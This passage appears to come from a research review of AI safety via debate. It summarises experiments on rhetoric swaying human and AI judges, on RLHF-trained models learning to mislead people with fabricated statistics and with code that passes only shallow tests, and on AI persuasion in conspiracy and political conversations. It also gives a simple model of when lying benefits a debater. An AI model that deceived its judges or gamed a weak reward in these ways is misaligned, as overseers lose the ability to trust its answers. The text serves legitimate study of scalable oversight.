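If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0, each extra judge reduces the variance of their average error. If ρ is 0.5, that variance never falls below half of a single judge's, however many judges are added. The top judges in this test shared most of their mistakes, and choosing judges whose mistakes differ would require knowing in advance which questions each one gets wrong.

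The panel data therefore support Voudouris's argument about shared bias better than the proposed remedy of diverse juries. Nobody has yet compared diverse and like-minded human juries in debates, and Carro and colleagues didn't try voting with mixed AI panels. Their debaters also defended statements that the researchers had chosen, whereas the argument for juries is about debaters that search for claims a judge will get wrong. Testing that argument would require seeing whether debaters can still find claims that a majority of the jury will get wrong.

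## Debates with rhetoric or confidence added to one side

Critics of debate worry that a dishonest debater could win through presentation. Some researchers have created this situation deliberately by making one side of a debate more rhetorical or more confident, then checking whether the verdicts change. These experiments directly test version (a) of the prediction, that rhetoric can move judges. They provide much weaker evidence about version (b), that optimizing debaters to win lowers judge accuracy, because rhetoric can push a judge toward the truth as easily as away from it.

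### Detective stories with a known culprit

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University, reports the main test with human judges. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had tended to think that person guilty. Each AI spoke three times, to set out the facts, make its accusation and rebut the other's. Neither could invent facts. The judges read the debate but not the story.

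In one story, Fiona Duncan steals a diamond necklace from a bed during a party. Her pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet, and Colonel Barrow wears a baggy suit with large pockets.

The researchers generated a plain debate for each story, then had the AI rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways.

| Change | What the rewritten side does | Shift toward that side (points) |
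|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one fact from its opening and measures everything else against it | 9.2 |
| Fallacy | Relies on a faulty form of argument, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 |
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason, with supporting facts | 11.1 |

Each change had two versions for each side, which gave 64 altered debates and 4 unaltered ones. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit.

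On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 66.9% of verdicts when it had the rhetoric and 49.7% when its opponent did. The 8.6 points are half of that gap. None of the four changes had a significant effect alone, since only about 75 people judged each one, and the differences between the four were well within what chance could produce.

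The figure is less precise than the interval suggests. In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts, more than it won with the rhetoric. Taken literally, rhetoric helped the second speaker a great deal but did not help the first. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this result may be due to chance.

Some of the four changes are also more purely rhetorical than others. Verbosity had the largest effect, but it gave the judge a real extra reason, which might reasonably sway a judge. Jargon is the cleanest test of presentation because it leaves the facts and reasoning unchanged.

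### Moving a judge and lowering accuracy

The effect is easier to compare with earlier results on the Elo scale, where 400 points multiply a debater's odds of winning by ten. In the statistical model that Liu and colleagues fitted, rhetoric multiplied the odds by 1.44, so it was worth

$$400\times\log_{10}(1.44)\approx 64\text{ points}$$

with an interval from about 22 to 105. Suppose the effect carried over to the story debates of Khan and colleagues and the technology debates of Carro and colleagues, where the truth advantage was about 346 and 53 points, and a liar used the rhetoric against an honest opponent who didn't. Judge accuracy would then fall from 88% to about 84% on the stories, and from 58% to about 48% on the technologies. The same rhetoric would be a nuisance where the truth has strong evidence behind it and would decide the outcome where it doesn't.

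In that calculation, only the liar has the rhetoric, but in the detective debates the truthful side had it just as often. The published totals imply that judges found the culprit about 60% of the time when the truthful side had the rhetoric and about 43% when the liar had it. Across all the altered debates, they were right about 51% of the time, the same as in the unaltered ones.

The average result doesn't show that rhetoric is harmless, because the researchers gave it to each side equally often, and effects of equal size in opposite directions would cancel out. The experiment does show that a debater rewarded for winning would gain from using such rhetoric, whichever answer it was defending. Accuracy would suffer if honest debaters refused to use it, or if some kinds of rhetoric worked only for falsehoods. Fallacies may be one such kind, since a debater with good reasons has less need for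 them.

The truthful side also had almost no advantage to lose, because judges of the plain debates were barely more accurate than a coin toss. This was partly because the researchers prepared two reasons for suspecting each person and two for clearing them, which gave both sides the same number of points to make. In a less scripted debate, the side accusing the real culprit might have more to say.

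In the necklace story, people who relied on physical evidence were right more often than those who didn't. Of the 50 people who explained their verdict, 34 relied on physical evidence, chiefly the heel marks, and 29 of them were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were right, and many of those who were wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets. But relying on physical evidence gave no such advantage in the story about a missing quarterback, and people rarely cited it in the remaining two stories. Across the stories, people who relied on it chose the side with the rhetoric about as often as everyone else.

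### The missing reply

When the researchers added rhetoric to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so nobody told the judge that the forensic vocabulary added nothing or that there was a third explanation besides the two offered. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can influence judgments even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, but their debaters had no opportunity to respond to the rhetoric itself.

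The researchers also had six AI models judge each rewritten debate, and kept it only if at least one model switched to the rhetorical side and none switched away from it. One version with jargon reduced the number of correct verdicts from five out of six to none. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and typical rhetoric may have less effect. This selection is arguably fair to critics of debate, since a debater trained to win would also keep the rhetoric that works. However, the researchers told their models which tricks to use, whereas the critic models trained at Google DeepMind picked up emphatic language without being told to.

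The results give little support to the idea that teaching judges to notice rhetoric would help. After their verdicts, 55% of people who had read an altered debate reported some bias in it, compared with 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. About 30% of the readers of altered debates correctly named the side with the rhetoric. These readers had voted for that side less often than the others had (48% compared with 63%), but some may simply have described whichever side they had voted against as biased.

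Those readers were also no more accurate, at 52% compared with 51%. In an experiment where rhetoric supports the correct side half the time, a judge who distrusts it loses about as many correct verdicts as they gain. People who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias toward the first speaker. But each story had a fixed speaking order, and the truthful side went first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

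### A plain truth against an emphatic falsehood

AI judges are also easily swayed when no one argues the other side. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added seven persuasion techniques to incorrect mathematics solutions, and all 14 AI judges tested frequently gave those solutions inflated scores. Rahman and colleagues found that a confidently wrong consultant sharply lowered AI judges' accuracy, but their accuracy was steadier in debates.

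Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, added a second speaker but allowed no replies. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to catch models that repeat common myths. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. Another, told never to express doubt, defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally. A third copy read both in random order, chose an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers ran this test with five small open-weight models and with word limits from 30 to 300.

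The simplest result to report would be the override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna wanted to count confident mistakes more heavily, so they weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence *c*:

$$\text{weighted override rate}=\frac{\text{sum of } c \text{ over the wrong verdicts}}{\text{sum of } c \text{ over all verdicts}}$$

To calculate the confidence *c*, the researchers divide the judge's rating of its own confidence by 5, then multiply the result by the probability the judge assigns to its preferred verdict when they compare "Answer A" with "Answer B". That probability is always between 0.5 and 1. In the paper's example, a judge rates its confidence 4 out of 5 and gives its verdict a probability of 0.92, so *c* is 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

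In an invented example, two judges each get one question in four wrong, so both have an ordinary override rate of 25%. The first judge's *c* is 0.9 for the mistake and 0.5 for each correct verdict, which gives a weighted rate of 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%. The second judge's *c* is 0.3 for the mistake and 0.9 for each correct verdict, which gives a weighted rate of 0.3/3.0, or 10%. Discarding uncertain verdicts would help with the second judge, but with the first it would mostly throw away correct ones.

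Agarwal and Khanna present their rates in charts, without quoting percentages. Most of the models made the fewest confident mistakes when each side had 90 to 120 words. The researchers suggest that shorter answers gave the judge too little information and longer ones left more room for emotional appeals. With longer answers, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. But Phi-4 remained quite confident when it did choose the falsehood. Most of the models also did worse on ordinary questions than on those written to trick them.

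The paper concludes that rhetorical style can sway a judge, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style. One of its questions asks which Spanish football club, a founder of La Liga, has a name beginning with "Real" and plays in white and black. The right answer is Real Union, and the persuasive copy answers "It is the legendary club, Real Madrid!!" A small model might well have chosen Real Madrid even if that answer had been presented neutrally. To test this, the researchers would have needed debates in which both sides were neutral, and others in which the side with the right answer was emphatic. Without those, the results don't show how many of the mistakes came from rhetoric and how many from a judge that didn't know the answer.

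### Skilled advocates before an AI court

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the advocate's effect on the decision. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases. In every decision, the two sides' arguments came from different models.

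Each advocate model appeared on either side at random. If the judges looked only at the merits of the case, every advocate should therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results for each pair of advocates departed from that:

$$\text{persuadability}=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and *n* is the number of trials between them. A score of 0.25 means one advocate won 75% of the time.

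Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, the range was 63% to just over 90%. The lower end of the averages is somewhat inflated because the formula counts any lead as persuasion. With roughly 100 trials per pair for each judge, a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 54%. All the judges still showed a statistically significant effect.

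A judge can score low on persuadability without judging independently. GPT-5-nano, set to reason as little as possible, was among the least persuadable judges, but this seems to be mainly because it couldn't tell which advocate was better. When the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed 58% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it was given only an argument against the decision it had reached alone, it reversed that decision 82% of the time.

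A good judge has to be persuadable to some degree. Otherwise, as Suttle said in Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026), there would be "no point in letting the parties argue their case." Suttle and Lillis found mixed evidence on whether the stronger advocates won for good reasons.

Two models each argued against a copy of themselves, with one copy given a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had used. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so the legal content mattered at least a little. However, the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The judges may have been responding to something that a trained reader doesn't value, but the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so they are an unreliable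 standard.

The experiment can't show whether skilled advocacy made the decisions worse, because the researchers chose cases with no agreed answer. When GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o, the verdict may have moved toward the better legal view or away from it. The researchers' worry about unequal representation also applies less to AI debate than to courts, where a party with a better lawyer or a better AI has an unfair advantage, because both sides use the same model in self-play.

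### If both sides are equally skilled

The prediction relevant to training is about two debaters who have both learned to persuade. Testing it requires equally skilled debaters, questions with known answers, and a chance for each debater to respond to the other's rhetoric.

| Design | Equal skill? | Known answers? | Can a side answer the other's rhetoric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No, one side has the rhetoric | Yes | No |
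| Agarwal and Khanna | No, only the falsehood has it | Yes | No |
| Suttle and Lillis, main trials | No, the advocates are different models | No | No |
| Suttle and Lillis, a model against its copy | Nearly, but one copy has extra material | No | No |
| Self-play over several rounds | Yes | Yes, if the experimenters choose such questions | Yes |

Only self-play meets all three conditions. But in the hidden-story experiments that used it, debaters improved both their evidence and their presentation, so the results don't show the effect of equal rhetoric alone.

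It might do nothing, if equal boosts cancel out as they do in the model that Liu and colleagues fitted. Rhetoric could also lower accuracy without favouring either side, by adding noise. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the evidence puts the truthful side one unit ahead in the judge's mind, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1. The judge is then right 84% of the time. Now let both sides use rhetoric that is equally effective on average but varies from one speech to the next, also with a standard deviation of 1. The three sources of variation combine to √3, or about 1.73, and the judge's accuracy becomes

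$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\right)\approx 0.72$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy has dropped by 12 points although neither side is the better speaker. Replies might prevent this if each debater can point out the other's empty rhetoric, or they might add more noise of their own.

The debaters' level of skill may also matter, even when both sides are equally skilled. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI persuaders in conversations. In its fourth experiment, the AI persuaders were more effective overall, but only the humans were significantly more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for falsehood. The researchers suggest that the truth advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. However, a conversation with a persuader is closer to consultancy than to debate.

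Liu and colleagues' method could settle much of this with a few changes. Researchers would add debates in which both sides use the rhetoric, let each side read and answer the other's actual words, and choose mysteries that judges usually solve after plain debates. If judges were less accurate when both sides used the rhetoric, that would be direct evidence for version (b).

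## One persuasive AI with no opponent

Debate's defenders accept that an AI rewarded for persuading people can mislead them, but they expect an opponent to prevent it. Judging how much an opponent helps requires knowing what happens without one. Khan and colleagues provided some evidence in consultancy experiments, where judges became less accurate when lone consultants were selected for persuasiveness. Other researchers have tested single persuaders on many thousands of people, and some have studied why the persuasion works.

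### Training on human approval

RLHF can make a model better at its task or only better at appearing correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to distinguish the two. They trained two models of 7 billion parameters each, small by today's standards. One chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong answer to QuALITY questions, then argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests. Both models picked their own answers and had to convince people of them, so the setup resembled the open consultancy that Roger described.

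The rewards imitated human judgement. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiments and the other on users' preferences between chatbots. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

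People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes with the text. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people accepted |
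|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on story answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time.

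Before training, the story model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it stuck to one answer, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One person accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. Programs written by the trained coding model were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of those tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to spot.

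When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that bugs in the training code explain much of the effect in the story results. The code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred. According to a check with GPT-4o, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer in 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward model didn't see the story at all. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

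Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the original cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. They tested only the reward based on chatbot preferences, and they didn't repeat the part in which people judged the answers. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

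In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, Wen's team replied that it had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. The story debates also hid the text from the judge, but the judge could see quotations, and an opponent who had read everything could point out what was missing. The team's reward model had only the argument, so it could do little more than reward whatever sounded right.

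The story experiment therefore shows what happens when a reward contains almost no information about the truth. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, though Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic is stronger evidence, because its judge could read the whole math problem.

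### For and against a conspiracy theory

Wen and colleagues let their models choose what to argue for, but researchers have to assign the sides to find out whether the truth is easier to argue for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average rating beforehand was about 55. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

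| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, neither side had a consistent advantage on average. But in the first experiment, large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory. Then, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. People in that experiment still rated the false side higher for the quality of its arguments and for telling them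 something new.

The instruction to be accurate cut the false side's effect by about two thirds and left the true side's effect roughly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it had started listing facts and they were evidence against it. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its usual effect. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. When asked to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

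An instruction may not survive training on a judge's verdicts, however. The honest-broker instructions that Kenton and colleagues gave their critic did not.

Making the arguments more accurate also didn't make them honest. Under the instruction, only 5.9% of the claims made for the theories were plainly false, down from 22.8%, but belief still rose. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. The model could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, and a program that checks quotations would pass all of those facts.

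### People who already know the answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the 2026 study by Cameron Jones and colleagues comparing human and AI persuaders, did find a truth advantage, but it depended on how sure people were to begin with. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

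Jones and colleagues combined the conversations from four experiments in which the adviser was an AI that disagreed with the participant. They used only each person's first and last conversations, where the adviser's record of being right or wrong couldn't distort the comparison. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. This gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

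Nearly all of this came from people who were already right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's success in talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. Over the same range, its success in correcting people who were wrong fell only from 83% to 77%. So the truth advantage mostly reflects what people knew before the conversation. That is little help to a developer, who needs debate for questions the judge can't already answer. Judges in the story debates began at about 50% confidence, where a lone AI in this study had almost no advantage from being right.

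The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The last column of the table applies the consultancy formula from earlier to the win rates, assuming the adviser is right half the time.

| Adviser | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Implied accuracy of the person advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 won more often than the human advisers on both sides, and people would have been right less often after talking to it. The human advisers' truth advantage was significant and GPT-5's fell just short (p = 0.06), but the two didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI has a smaller truth advantage.

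People may also do better when arguing for the truth partly because they are bad at defending what they don't believe. When human advisers had to argue against their own first answer, they won 74% of the time if the assigned answer was right and only 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their first answer, they won 56% and 43% of the time, respectively. In the NYU debates, the human debaters also did much better with the right answer, even though they had no honesty tuning. They had read the story and usually knew when they were defending a falsehood, which may have made them less convincing.

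Participants also had trouble learning whom to trust. In one experiment, where nobody told them whether their answers were right, an adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations persuaded them 89% of the time in the fifth, and an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 90% of the time. In another experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the figures were 61% and 95%. A judge supervising AI on questions without an answer key gets no such feedback, so an opponent may be the only one to raise any doubt.

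### More claims in less time

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for what makes AI persuasive by having it compete with increasingly skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

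The AI models still moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI then beat them by 4.1 points. The gap closed completely only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

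The restriction reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

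Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about politics but less so about AI supervision, where training uses a verdict that the judge gives as soon as the argument ends.

### Does selecting for persuasion make an AI less accurate?

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), a team that included some of the same researchers, measured how deliberately making an AI more persuasive affects the accuracy of its claims. They ran political conversations with 76,977 people in Britain and checked 466,769 of the AI's claims. One of their methods closely resembled best-of-N. They trained a reward model on past conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The AI then wrote at least 12 replies at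 each turn, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

For open-weight models, this selection raised the effect on opinions by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It raised the effect on opinions by only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less and left less to choose from.

Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and the AI was most persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence. Under those instructions, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the others. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. However, training open-weight models to imitate the most persuasive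 earlier conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models significantly more persuasive.

The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. An AI that tries to sound well informed apparently runs out of solid facts and then makes false claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers took the total number of claims into account.

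In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The experiments support part of what critics of debate predicted, because selection for persuasion made an unopposed AI less truthful. They can't show that it made anyone's judgement less accurate. These figures describe only the AI's claims, and someone can reach a sound view on housing policy after hearing a wrong statistic. The topics were also political, so there was no answer key for checking people's conclusions.

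### What an opponent changes

For an AI arguing alone, a false claim is nearly free. If listeners can't tell that it is false, it counts as one more piece of evidence. In debate, it also gives the opponent something to attack. A simple model shows when that is enough to discourage lying. Suppose that a false claim gains a debater *g* points of the judge's confidence if it stands and costs *L* points if the judge comes to see that it is false, which happens with probability *q*. The claim is worth making as long as

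$$(1-q)\,g > q\,L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{g}{g+L}$$

If *g* = 1 and *L* = 5, which are made-up figures, lying benefits the AI on average as long as the judge recognizes fewer than one in six false claims. Without an opponent, *q* is close to zero. With one, *q* is the chance that the opponent exposes the claim multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts the correction. If the opponent catches 90% of false claims and the judge accepts half of its corrections, *q* is 0.45 and the AI loses by lying. If the judge accepts only 15% of them, *q* is 0.135, and lying would still benefit the AI even if the opponent caught every false claim.

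Costello and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence that people can recognize a correction. After an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants had a second conversation rebutting its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the AI argued for it. One participant began 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, was 99% sure after the AI argued for it, and was 10% sure after the correction.

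But the researchers also told these people that the first AI had misled them, and the first AI had no chance to reply. A debate judge hears two AIs contradict each other and has to work out which one is lying, and judges have sometimes failed, as Gemini Pro 1.5 did on the logic problems. A dishonest debater can also present a false correction of a true claim. If people are as poor at spotting falsehoods in debate as they were in the political conversations, a false correction may persuade them as well as a true one.

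Misleading arguments made from true facts are even harder to correct, because there is no false statement to expose. The opponent has to supply the missing context and persuade the judge that it matters. This is possible when the opponent can quote the context from a passage, as in the debate about the Russian spy Pashkov. But the context missing from a conspiracy theory is often background knowledge that doesn't fit in a quotation.

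The advantage of making many claims should be smaller in debate. Both sides are AIs, so neither writes faster than the other, and most protocols limit length. Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per round, about half the length of a typical message from the unrestricted AI to Hackenburg's participants. But a word limit can also protect a liar. A debater can falsely claim in one sentence that a program fails on some input, and its opponent may need a worked example to show that it doesn't.

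We can't predict much about the verdict in a debate from how far belief moves in one-sided conversations. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points when it argued for them and lowered it by about the same amount when it argued against them. If the two effects added up, a debate would leave the average person where they started, but each side's arguments might be much less effective once the other had answered them. Jones and colleagues suggest using factual questions like theirs to test the debate format of Khan and colleagues. The technology debates of Carro and colleagues came fairly close to that, and they made people more accurate.
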